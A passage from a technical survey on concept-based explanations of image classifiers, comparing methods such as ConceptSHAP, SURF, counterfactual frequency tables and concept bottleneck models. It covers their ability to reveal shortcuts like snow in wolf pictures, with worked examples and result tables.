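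This works because some regions contain only snow or only fur. In a real network, however, a region's activations often reflect much of the picture. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a late layer of VGG-16, where each position responds to a 164-by-164-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Such a square seldom shows the background without the animal.

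Suppose that every region contains both snow and fur, and the activations are (4, 3, 2), (2, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 2). The snow and fur directions still rebuild them exactly, but so do the directions (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4), with one third of each rebuilding the last region. One unit of (4, 3, 2) adds 6 to the wolf score, and one unit of (2, 3, 4) adds 3. An investigator who got this second factorisation would see two concepts that both show fur on snow and both count in favour of "wolf". They could not tell that the classifier ignores fur, and since both factorisations fit exactly, the fit gives no reason to prefer the first.

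### Completeness

Someone who has found ten concepts will want to know whether they account for the classifier's decisions or whether something important is missing. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a **completeness** score. They keep only the amounts of the concepts in each region and train a small network to turn these amounts back into activations. The rest of the classifier then processes the rebuilt activations as usual. The score is

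η = (a_concepts − a_chance) / (a_classifier − a_chance)

where a_concepts is the best accuracy that the rebuilt activations allow, a_classifier the accuracy of the original classifier and a_chance the accuracy of guessing. If a classifier with 50 classes is right 90 per cent of the time, and still right 86 per cent of the time with rebuilt activations, its concepts have a completeness of (86 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.95.

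A concept's effect on its own may not show how much it contributes to a set of concepts. Suppose a classifier answers A if an odd number of m properties is present, and each property is independently present in half of the pictures. Knowing all but one of the properties is no better than guessing, so the completeness of any m − 1 concepts is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. To divide the credit fairly, Yeh and colleagues consider every order in which the concepts could be added and average the gain in completeness when each concept is added. With two properties, each gets a score of one half. They call this score ConceptSHAP, a name that other researchers also use for the whole method.

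Their discovery method searches directly for directions with high completeness. It also rewards directions that closely match some of the regions and differ from one another, to make the concepts easier to recognise.

To test the method, the team generated pictures from 15 shapes, such as a cross. Each shape had an even chance of appearing in a picture, independently of the others, with a random colour and position. Every picture had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. The other ten shapes could not help a network predict any label, so the team knew the relevant concepts in advance.

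Each discovery method had to return five concepts. Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at ten example pictures for each concept and chose the most common shape from a list of all 15. Eight students judged each method. The table shows how many of the five relevant shapes they identified on average:

| Discovery method | Relevant shapes identified |
|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 |
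| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 3.9 |
| k-means clustering | 3.8 |
| ACE, applied to patches | 3.0 |
| ACE, applied to segments | 2.8 |

Someone choosing five times at random would find about 1.5 relevant shapes, so every method provided useful information. The weaker methods found the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked out irrelevant shapes.

This is a success in recovering concepts, but the test conditions were favourable. The students had a list of the possible shapes, and the methods were set to find exactly as many concepts as there were relevant shapes. The study also did not examine how the shapes combined to produce a label, which is part of the learned rule. Most importantly, the shapes appeared independently of one another, whereas a shortcut tends to appear together with the intended target.

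Yeh and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier for 50 kinds of animal and obtained 53 concepts. One of them, a grass texture, was important for identifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and others showed sand, sky or sea. These could be shortcuts, but the team did not test this by changing the grass in the pictures.

### What completeness guarantees

Yeh and colleagues' score measures accuracy against the correct labels, so it does not check whether the rebuilt version makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare it with the classifier's own outputs instead. They treat many discovery methods as autoencoders, in which an encoder computes the concept amounts and a decoder turns these back into activations. They then define three errors, each a root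 mean square over the pictures:

- The reconstruction error R is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- The fidelity error F is the difference between the outputs that the classifier computes from the two.
- The completeness error C is the smallest error that any function of the concept amounts could achieve in predicting the original outputs.

They prove that

C ≤ F ≤ L × R

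where L limits how much the rest of the classifier can magnify a change in the activations. If the rest is a single weighted sum, L is the length of the list of weights, seen as a vector. For the weights (1, 1, −½) this is 1.5, so a reconstruction error of 0.2 can cause an error of at most 0.3 in the wolf score.

Kůr and colleagues checked the result on a ResNet-50 with five kinds of autoencoder and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the upper limit just before the final layer, and about a tenth slightly earlier in the network. A method that rebuilds the activations well therefore produces nearly complete concepts, even if nobody designed it for completeness.

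But a set of concepts can be complete without being meaningful. Treating every activation as a concept would give perfect completeness without explaining anything. In the factorisation with mixed regions, the two directions that both show fur on snow are just as complete as the separate directions for snow and fur. Kůr and colleagues therefore write that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

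### When discovered concepts are the true ones

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) ask when a method is guaranteed to find the right concepts. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 misclassified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, so an investigator can diagnose the error only if the method separates "darkness" from the lantern.

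In their model, K properties generate each picture, such as the colour of a wall or the size of an object. The list z contains the values of these properties, and the network's activations are e = Dz, where the matrix D mixes the properties in a fixed way. A discovery method has to find a matrix M that undoes the mixing, so that each entry of Me depends on exactly one property. The order and scale of the entries don't matter. Leemann and colleagues prove that four methods succeed if the following conditions hold:

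| Method | Conditions on the properties | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | D keeps the properties at right angles and preserves their scale |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, and at most one has a normal distribution | D is invertible |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None on their distribution | Each property affects different pixels |
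| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None on their distribution | The properties' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary between pictures |

The team developed DMA and IMA for this purpose. Both also require D to be invertible and the network to respond only to picture changes that the properties could cause.

PCA fails with correlated properties because it looks for directions along which the amounts are uncorrelated. In the small network from the discussion of TCAV, the score depends only on the background. Suppose the network's activations for the object and the background have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. PCA then returns (1, 1)/√2 as its main direction, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variance. Badly chosen concept pictures produced the same faulty vector for TCAV, so the classifier again seems to rely on "object on its usual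 background" even though it ignores the object. ICA has a similar problem because it looks for amounts that are statistically independent.

A shortcut is by definition correlated with the intended target. If the probe set contains the same correlation as the training data, the guarantees for PCA and ICA therefore do not hold when an investigator is looking for a shortcut. The investigator could choose a probe set without the correlation, but only if they already suspected the cue.

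DMA could separate a wolf from the snow around it even if the two tended to appear together, because they occupy different pixels. It is not guaranteed to separate the colour and shape of a single object, though IMA sometimes can. In a small experiment with a bar that varied in colour, width and height in the picture, IMA recovered the properties and DMA did not. DMA succeeded and IMA failed with four bars that each occupied their own pixels but did not meet IMA's condition about relative strengths.

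The paper's abstract reports up to 29 per cent better alignment with the true properties. Alignment is scored from 0 to 1 and is high if each discovered concept predicts exactly one property and each property corresponds to one concept. The 29 per cent gain came from a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures in which the colours of the floor and the background were correlated. The network's own activations scored 0.497, and DMA raised this to 0.641. ICA reached 0.574, so DMA's score was about 12 per cent higher than ICA's.

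A separate experiment is closer to the question of task recovery because it used a classifier. Its classes depended on an object's colour, shape and orientation and on the colour of the wall behind it. Floor colour did not define the classes, but Leemann and colleagues correlated it with wall colour, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. They controlled the strength of the correlation by setting the typical difference between the two colour values, which ranged from 0 to 1. A smaller difference meant a stronger correlation.

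| Method | No correlation | Difference 0.2 | Difference 0.15 | Difference 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own activations | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA worked best when the colours were uncorrelated, but its score fell by more than half when they were moderately correlated. DMA did best with correlated colours, though its scores were far below 1. An investigator who doesn't know how the properties are related can't tell which method to trust.

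The guarantees also assume that the number of properties is known and equals the number of activations, which is six in this classifier. Larger networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, and nobody knows how many properties they represent. Leemann and colleagues still applied DMA to a bird classifier with 512 activations, and one concept it discovered ordered the birds from black to white. They acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet the conditions.

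### Comparing explanations with random ones

Completeness permits any translation from concepts to classes, however complicated. Kumar and Ahuja object that a reader has to make this translation mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), therefore allows only a weighted sum. For each class c it computes

ŷ_c = Σ α_c,k p_c,k

where p_c,k is the amount of concept k in the picture, α_c,k is the importance that the explanation assigns to it for that class, and the sum covers all the concepts. In the first factorisation of the wolf pictures, this gives 0.75 × 3 + 1.25 × 0 = 2.25, exactly the score the classifier computes. SURF then measures the differences between ŷ and the classifier's scores for all classes, not just the predicted one. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences.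 This probability error is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

To check SURF against earlier measures, Kumar and Ahuja used an explanation that is correct by construction, namely the classifier's own final weights. They then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and finally replaced its directions as well. A sensible measure should report no error for the original explanation and more error as the randomness increases. The table shows the probability errors for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object:

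| Explanation | Measure used with ICE | Yeh and colleagues' measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own weights | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importance | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importance and directions | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

Neither earlier measure uses the importance scores, so neither detects that they are random. Yeh and colleagues' measure gave the completely random explanation a much better result than the correct one. It relies on a trained translation with about a million adjustable numbers, so a good result may reflect what this translation learned rather than the quality of the concepts.

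Many researchers instead test explanations by deleting the most important concepts and measuring how far the classifier's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests and left them out of the comparison, because deleting one concept may affect others and the altered pictures or activations may be unlike any that occurred during training.

They then used SURF to evaluate seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class:

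| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the completely random explanation, and CDISCO had a larger one. The last column shows why agreement on the top class is not enough. ICE almost always gives the same top class as the classifier, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Only MCD and its successor HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts rose.

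The errors are large partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class. The concepts for "wolf" may then describe pictures of huskies poorly. This is a problem for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut causes errors on pictures of other classes, for instance when a husky on snow is called a wolf. It might not matter to someone who only wants to know why a wolf was classified correctly.

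ConceptSHAP was the method that recovered all five relevant shapes, so its result needs a more careful reading. Its training allows a complicated mapping from concepts to activations, so it can find the right concepts even if a weighted sum of their amounts does not give the class scores. SURF requires that the weighted sum give those scores, which is fair at the final layer, where the classifier itself computes a weighted sum. SURF cannot evaluate explanations of earlier layers, because the classifier does not compute the scores from those layers with a weighted sum.

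An explanation can also pass SURF without helping anyone recover the task. The explanation with no error consists of one direction per class, copied from the classifier's weights. Someone who looked at the pictures furthest along the "wolf" direction would see the classifier's most confident examples of wolves, probably on snow, and would still have to work out whether the classifier relied on the wolf or the snow.

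### Counting which edits change the answer

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, avoid having to name directions by starting from regions that already have names. A segmentation program divides each picture into labelled regions such as "rock" or "tree". The method edits one region at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or having an image generator fill it with something else, and checks whether the predicted class changes. A counterfactual frequency table lists how often editing regions with each label changes the prediction across the whole dataset, so the investigator doesn't need to read hundreds of separate explanations.

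Hinns and Martens first gave each class of handwritten digits its own background colour. Changing the background changed the prediction every time, but the background was the only region they tested, so no other label could have appeared in the table.

A more informative test used photographs of six activities. In the training photographs, climbing always took place on rock walls, while the test photographs showed indoor climbing walls and other unfamiliar settings. The classifier correctly labelled 99.4 per cent of the training photographs and 21.4 per cent of the test photographs, where guessing would give about 17 per cent. When the researchers blurred regions in the training photographs of climbing, 46.2 per cent of the edits that changed the classifier's answer involved rock, followed by trees at 11.7 per cent. This fits the poor test results, but rock probably also covers a large part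 of many climbing photographs, and blurring a large region might change the answer whatever it shows. A control classifier trained on climbing photographs with varied backgrounds would have helped to separate the effect of relying on rock from the effect of blurring a large region.

The researchers also planted a cue. They added watermarks to 10 per cent of the training pictures of horses, then trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras. Removing a watermark changed the answer in only 1.2 per cent of all training pictures, which put "watermark" in seventh place, behind "tree", "grass" and even "sky". This is partly because just 5 per cent of the pictures had one. The researchers therefore also calculated how often an edit changed the answer when a label was present:

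| Label | Edits that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Watermark | 24.5% |
| Banner | 23.8% |
| Rock | 21.7% |
| Sand | 21.2% |
| Tree | 16.3% |

The watermark now ranks first, but only narrowly. Someone who didn't know about it would have as much reason to suspect banners, and the study does not establish whether the network relied on those. The study had no control network trained without watermarks, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers segmented all other regions with a program whose fixed list of labels does not include watermarks. To find the watermarks, they had to prompt a second segmentation program with the word "watermark", so this test did not discover a concept that nobody had named.

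Like the deletions in FunnyBirds, single edits can miss a cue if the rest of the picture is enough for the classifier to give the same answer. Other edits change too much. When the image generator replaced the water around boats with grass, it sometimes also altered the faces of the people on board, so a change in the predicted class may not be due to the water.

### A bias in the data is not yet a learned rule

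In *ConceptScope*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025) look for possible shortcuts in the dataset itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for the ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder typically has 16 or 32 times as many concepts as CLIP's layer has activations. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and large concept amounts, so most concepts are absent from any given region. A language model, GPT-4o, then describes each concept from the pictures in which it is strongest.

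ConceptScope sorts the concepts for each class into three groups: target, context and bias. Target concepts, such as the shell of a sea turtle, are needed to recognise the class. All others are context, and a context concept that is unusually strong in pictures of the class counts as a bias. For example, about 75 per cent of the ImageNet photographs labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15 per cent were taken under water.

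The method identifies target concepts by hiding the region that shows a concept, and then hiding everything except that region. Suppose the classifier's confidence that a picture shows a turtle is 0.30. If it falls to 0.15 when the shell is hidden, the shell's necessity is 0.30/0.15 = 2. If it is 0.27 when only the shell is visible, the shell's sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9. The average of these two scores over all pictures of the class determines whether the shell counts as a target concept. A context concept counts as a bias if its average strength is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. Because this threshold is relative, it will tend to flag something in most classes, including those with fairly varied pictures.

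The confidence in these calculations is CLIP's estimate of how well a picture matches the class name, and no classifier trained on the dataset is involved. ConceptScope can therefore reveal that turtles and beaches tend to appear together in ImageNet, but not whether a particular classifier uses the beach to recognise turtles. Two classifiers trained on these photographs would get the same report even if one relied on the shell and the other on the sand.

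Choi and colleagues report that their method reliably detects the link between birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds photographs. But the three networks that Dhimoila and colleagues examined did not seem to have learned that link. Reporting that these networks rely on the background would be a false alarm, even though the link exists in the photographs.

Knowing about a bias in the data still helps an investigator choose which cues to test, sometimes including cues that a search for errors would miss because the test pictures share the bias. Choi and colleagues use their concepts to divide test pictures into groups and measure a classifier's accuracy in each. Lower accuracy on turtles under water would be some evidence that the classifier relies on the beach, though turtles may also be harder to see in water. Pasting the same turtle onto both backgrounds would remove most of that ambiguity.

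## Classifiers built to predict through concepts

Developers can build concepts into a classifier instead of translating its activations into concepts after training. A **concept bottleneck model** first computes a score for each concept on a fixed list, then computes the class from these scores alone. In an example from *Measuring What Matters*, a model scores a photograph of skin for dots and streaks and computes the probability of melanoma from those scores. A doctor can check whether the streaks are there and whether they raise the probability as they should.

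### From picture to concepts to class

Let g be the step from picture to concept scores and h the step from scores to class, so that the model computes h(g(x)) for a picture x. Besides its class, each training picture needs a yes-or-no label for every concept. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe three ways to train the two steps. Developers can train them independently, so that h learns from the true concept labels. They can train them sequentially, so that h learns from the scores of the finished g. Or they can train both steps jointly by minimising

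class error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concept labels count.

If h is a weighted sum or a short list of rules, a person can read it. Suppose a wolf classifier computes 5 × snow + 0.2 × grey fur − 2. The weights show that it relies on snow, without anyone having to collect pictures of snow, choose a layer or guess what a direction means. A person can also set the snow score to 0 and see whether the class changes. Since the class depends on the picture only through the concept scores, the weights appear to give the learned rule.

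But the learned rule maps the picture to the class, and g is still an ordinary neural network. The weights describe the rule correctly only if the "snow" score depends on the snow in the picture and nothing else.

### A rule about legs that detects snow

Suppose the concept list contains "grey fur" and "long legs" but not "snow", and every grey animal in the training pictures has long legs while no other animal does. Write G and L for the two scores. Both detectors are always right if a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". However, a bright background raises the score for long legs by 0.1. If the labels match the snow, h can learn to answer "wolf" whenever 8L − 7G − 0.5 is positive:

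| Picture | G | L | 8L − 7G − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait, no snow | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Husky |
| Neither trait, snow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Wolf |
| Both traits, no snow | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Husky |
| Both traits, snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Wolf |

The classifier outputs "wolf" exactly when there is snow, but someone who read the weights would conclude that it relies on long legs and the absence of grey fur. Researchers call this **leakage**. The scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and h uses it.

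Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 reveals the problem, which concept accuracy does not show because it is 100 per cent for both concepts. After rounding, the formula gives 0.5 for every animal with both traits and −0.5 for every other animal, with or without snow. If the four kinds of picture are equally common, class accuracy drops from 100 per cent to 50.

### Leakage in trained networks

Mahinpei and colleagues looked for leakage using concepts that could not help with the task. They took handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The task was to tell odd from even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every picture, so with true concept labels h would be only 50 per cent accurate, the same as chance. The model reached 69 per cent, even though the team trained the steps sequentially and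 so did not use the odd and even labels to train g.

A graded score for "is a 4" shows how closely a picture resembles a 4, which varies even among digits that are not 4s. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the pictures varied most. This direction alone could be used to tell odd from even digits with 86 per cent accuracy.

Meaningless concepts work too. In another experiment, the team drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as being on one side of a boundary. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

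| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network trained directly on the pixels reached 99 per cent. With enough concepts, most of the information in the image passes through the bottleneck, so high class accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Yes-or-no labels reduce this leakage but don't eliminate it.

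A third experiment tested an incomplete list of concepts. The data came from three independent numbers, and the label indicated whether at least two of them were positive. The concept list included only the signs of the first two numbers. These signs determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, both labels are equally likely, so predictions based on these two concepts alone can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. The team trained the two steps jointly, and for small values of λ the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, because the scores for the first two signs also carried information about the third.

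This also means that removing a shortcut from a classifier's concept list and retraining it may not stop the classifier from using the shortcut. If "snow" is no longer on the list, joint training can encode snow in the scores for other concepts, and the weights will no longer show its use. Adding an extra, unnamed score for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because that score did not consistently match the concept and the named scores still carried information about it.

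### Does the bill score depend on the bill?

Even a yes-or-no answer without any leakage can mislead if g bases it on the wrong part of the picture. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained a concept detector on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, then edited the bill out of a photograph. The detector still reported with high confidence three concepts describing the bill. It did the same for two of them after the researchers removed the whole head.

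One edited photograph is only an illustration, but the team also compared the detector's accuracy across test pictures. For each pair of concepts, they separated pictures containing both or neither from those containing only one. A detector that recognises each concept by itself should be about equally accurate on both groups. For strongly correlated concepts, the detector was less accurate on pictures containing only one.

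To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated pictures of six kinds of solid, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of triangles). They varied how often these two appeared together in training, then tested the detectors on pictures where all the shapes appeared independently. With the full training set, the detectors remained accurate up to a correlation of about 0.9. With smaller sets, accuracy fell at lower correlations. When the torus and the icosphere always appeared together in training, test accuracy was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere. The network had apparently learned to detect the torus and to report an icosphere whenever it found a torus.

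A reader could not detect this from the second step. If h gave a large weight to "icosphere", the stated rule would include a shape the network had never learned to recognise. The team got promising first results by training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to pictures that show only one of a correlated pair. This remedy needs at least a few such pictures, and there are none when the correlation is perfect.

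Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turn the idea into a general requirement. A concept's local region is the smallest part of the picture that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A concept score respects locality if changes outside this region leave it alone. The team tests this in three ways:

- An algorithm searches for the change outside the region that alters the score the most.
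- The researchers compare the score with its values for other pictures in which the concept has the same true value, and record the largest difference.
- They cover the concept's own region, which should change the score, and then the regions of unrelated concepts, which should not.

Raman and colleagues report that many concept-based models fail to respect locality, even on data without any shortcut to exploit. The three tests differ in how much they reveal about the learned rule. The first uses artificial changes that may never occur in practice, and the second gives a high value if the detector badly misjudges even one comparison picture. The third, covering regions, most directly tests what the score depends on, although a covered region is also an unusual input for the network.

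### Rules recovered from digits

The most favourable evidence comes from a model designed to make its rules explicit. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum with a set of learned rules. In each rule, every concept is either required to be present, required to be absent, or irrelevant. For each picture, a neural network called the selector chooses a rule, and the model checks whether the concepts satisfy it.

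The team tested the model on two sets of digit pictures with known labelling rules. One task was to add two digits, and the other was to say whether a coloured digit was odd or even. The concept list for the second task included both the digits and the colours. The model found all the correct rules in every run. A typical rule for the coloured digits was that the label is "even" if the digit is 2, with red and green marked as irrelevant.

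This success required a lot of supervision. Every training picture had a correct label for every concept, and the team used yes-or-no concepts to avoid leakage. During training, the model applied its rules to the true concept labels instead of its own predictions, so much of the task was to find how one label depends on the others, without using the pictures. The result is the labelling rule, which is also the learned rule to the extent that the detectors are right. They seem to have been right nearly all the time on the coloured digits, where accuracy was 99.1 per cent. On photographs of birds, where detectors can detect a bill that isn't there, the learned rule could differ from the labelling rule.

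Marking colour as irrelevant is also less impressive if colour did not help to predict the label. A harder test would make most even digits red in training and check whether the rules still left out colour. The model could probably pass if it had correct labels for both digit and colour, and if the pattern had some exceptions. But developers can label every shortcut in every picture only if they already know what the shortcuts are.

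The selector is a further weakness because it takes the picture itself as input. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for it to decide the class by itself. One rule always gives yes, one gives yes only if every concept is present, and one gives yes only if every concept is absent. The selector can pick the first rule to produce a yes, or whichever of the other two the concepts do not satisfy to produce a no. The rulebook would then be readable but would not show what task the classifier learned. To discourage this, the team adds a term to the training objective that favours rules resembling the concepts of the pictures they apply to.

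The team's results show a milder form of this bypass. When they removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task, the model's accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 94.7 per cent, while that of a decision tree limited to the remaining concepts fell from 96.7 to 77.6. The team counts the small drop as an advantage, which it is for accuracy. But it also means that information about the missing digits reaches the answer through the model's choice of rule, and a reader who wants to know the learned rule can't see this in the rulebook.

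The rulebook does let developers verify before deployment that the model will never break a given condition, such as "never answer 'apple' if the concept 'blue' is present", whichever rule the selector chooses. This guarantee applies only to the concepts the model detects, so the model could still answer "apple" for a blue object if the detector misclassifies it as red.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

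Few projects have a label for every concept in every picture. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model builds on an already trained network and leaves its activations unchanged. It learns a projection from these activations to concept scores and a new final step from the scores to classes. The concept labels come either from a separate collection of pictures, as with CAVs, or from a network that matches pictures with words.

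*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) first replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

The reason is simple algebra. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the model computes two meaningless scores:

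s = a₁ + 2a₂ and t = 3a₁ + a₂

The final step can recover both activations exactly, since a₁ = (2t − s)/5 and a₂ = (3s − t)/5, and then classify as the original network did. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that this also works for larger layers with a linear final step. It requires only as many random scores as there are independent directions in which the activations vary, which may be far fewer than the number of activations.

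To check whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the team used Elements, the generated pictures of coloured and textured shapes on which Nicolson and colleagues tested CAVs. Here each picture showed one object from 36 classes, such as "red striped square", and the true concepts were known. After training each model, the team replaced its final step with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the scores do measure the named concepts, the correct rule should work at least as well as the trained step.

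| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained final step | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

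The trained final step is almost perfect in every row, so class accuracy doesn't show which models have meaningful concepts. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule is barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 3 per cent of the time. Concept accuracy is also a poor guide here, because Grounding DINO rarely found the concepts, and a detector that always answers "absent" is right about most of them. When the figure in the last column is low, a reader can't assume that each score measures the concept it is named after. A low figure doesn't prove that every weight in the trained step is misleading, though, since the step may partly be correcting scores that are consistently too high or too low.

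Random errors in the concept labels did little harm because they average out in training, but systematic errors do not. If the labelling network applies the label "boat" whenever an image contains water, the projection learns to detect water under the name "boat". The stated rule "ship if boat" would then look sensible even though the classifier was using water as a shortcut.

The team proposes two warning signs. The first, for concepts learned from a separate collection, is how easily a simple classifier can tell that collection from the task's own pictures. This measure needs no concept labels for the task, and its correlation with the actual concept errors was more than 0.9 across four versions of Elements. The second is how strongly the errors in automatic labels correlate with the network's activations, which can be calculated only with the true labels. Grounding DINO's labels were slightly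 better on this second measure than those of CLIP and DINOv3, yet the correct rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's labels. The models also differed in how they used the labels, which could have affected the comparison, but the second measure doesn't yet look reliable enough for choosing a labelling method.

### Robots and Sudoku boards with known rules

The benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* separate the two steps of a bottleneck by fixing the labelling rule in advance. In one, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and the board is valid if all 27 are true. Developers who know this rule can write it into h instead of training it. When they did, flipping 30 per cent of the training labels did not reduce accuracy, while a trained h lost about 5 points and an ordinary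 network about 20. Even with a correct h, the model still depends on the accuracy of g. If each concept score is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 24 per cent of valid boards.

The other benchmark shows cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot gets a score based on its features, and a robot with a positive score is probably a Glorp. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points, elbows subtract 2, and the researchers subtract another 16.5 from every robot's score. The researchers left elbows off the concept list. They also trained the models on only six of the ten types of feet, although 40 per cent of the test robots had one of the other four.

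They compared five lists of concepts. For each, they measured accuracy before and after a person with perfect knowledge had corrected the concept scores of the robots whose classification seemed most likely to change:

| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the labelling rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| The same, with six types of feet instead of "pointy feet" | 77.6% | 85.7% |
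| The second list, with labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88 per cent. After corrections, only the model with the right concepts did better. The second list has six foot concepts, all of which are false for a robot with an unfamiliar type of foot, so corrections cannot indicate that its feet are pointy.

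The last three rows are more troubling because true information about the concepts made the models less accurate. To find out why, the researchers repeated the corrections with each model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Among the robots they corrected, this lowered the accuracy of the model with CLIP labels by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true values. For the other two automatic lists, the loss was the same with either kind of correction. The researchers conclude that these models rely on leakage, which rounding removes, as it did in the example with long legs. Part of the loss may also occur because a correction in these models sets the score to an unusually high or low value. For the first two lists, where h had learned from true concept labels, rounding the model's own answers had no effect.

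The same pattern appeared on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent for a bottleneck trained on human concept labels, and lowered it from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent for one trained on automatic labels. Someone choosing between the two by ordinary test accuracy would therefore pick the model with automatic labels, even though its concepts are less meaningful. The accuracy figures come from a single training run.

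Even the model with human-quality labels can have weights that imply a rule it doesn't follow. In the robot pictures, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, the knee detector did no better than chance. Yet h had learned from the true concept labels to give knees a negative weight for "Glorp", so a reader of its weights would think the classifier responds to knees. When the researchers prevented h from giving knees a negative weight, the weight became zero and the classifier became more accurate on uncorrected test robots. The new weights better describe what the classifier does with a picture, although the original weights are closer to the labelling rule.

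## Explanations written as sentences or rules

Several recent systems describe a classifier's behaviour in a sentence, such as "the classifier prefers vases with flowers in them", and most use a language model to write it. A sentence can state how properties combine, and anyone can check it against new pictures. But a language model can write a plausible sentence without any evidence from the classifier.

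### From a description to an experiment

The simplest approach is to collect the pictures that a classifier scores highest and have a language model describe what they have in common. For the wolf classifier, the description would probably be "wolves in snow", which does not show whether the classifier relies on the wolves or the snow.

Newer systems add experiments, in a loop of four steps:

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis, such as "the classifier relies on snow".
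2. An image generator or editor produces pictures that should score high if the hypothesis is right, and others that should score low.
3. The classifier scores the pictures.
4. The language model compares the scores with the prediction, then keeps, narrows or replaces the hypothesis.

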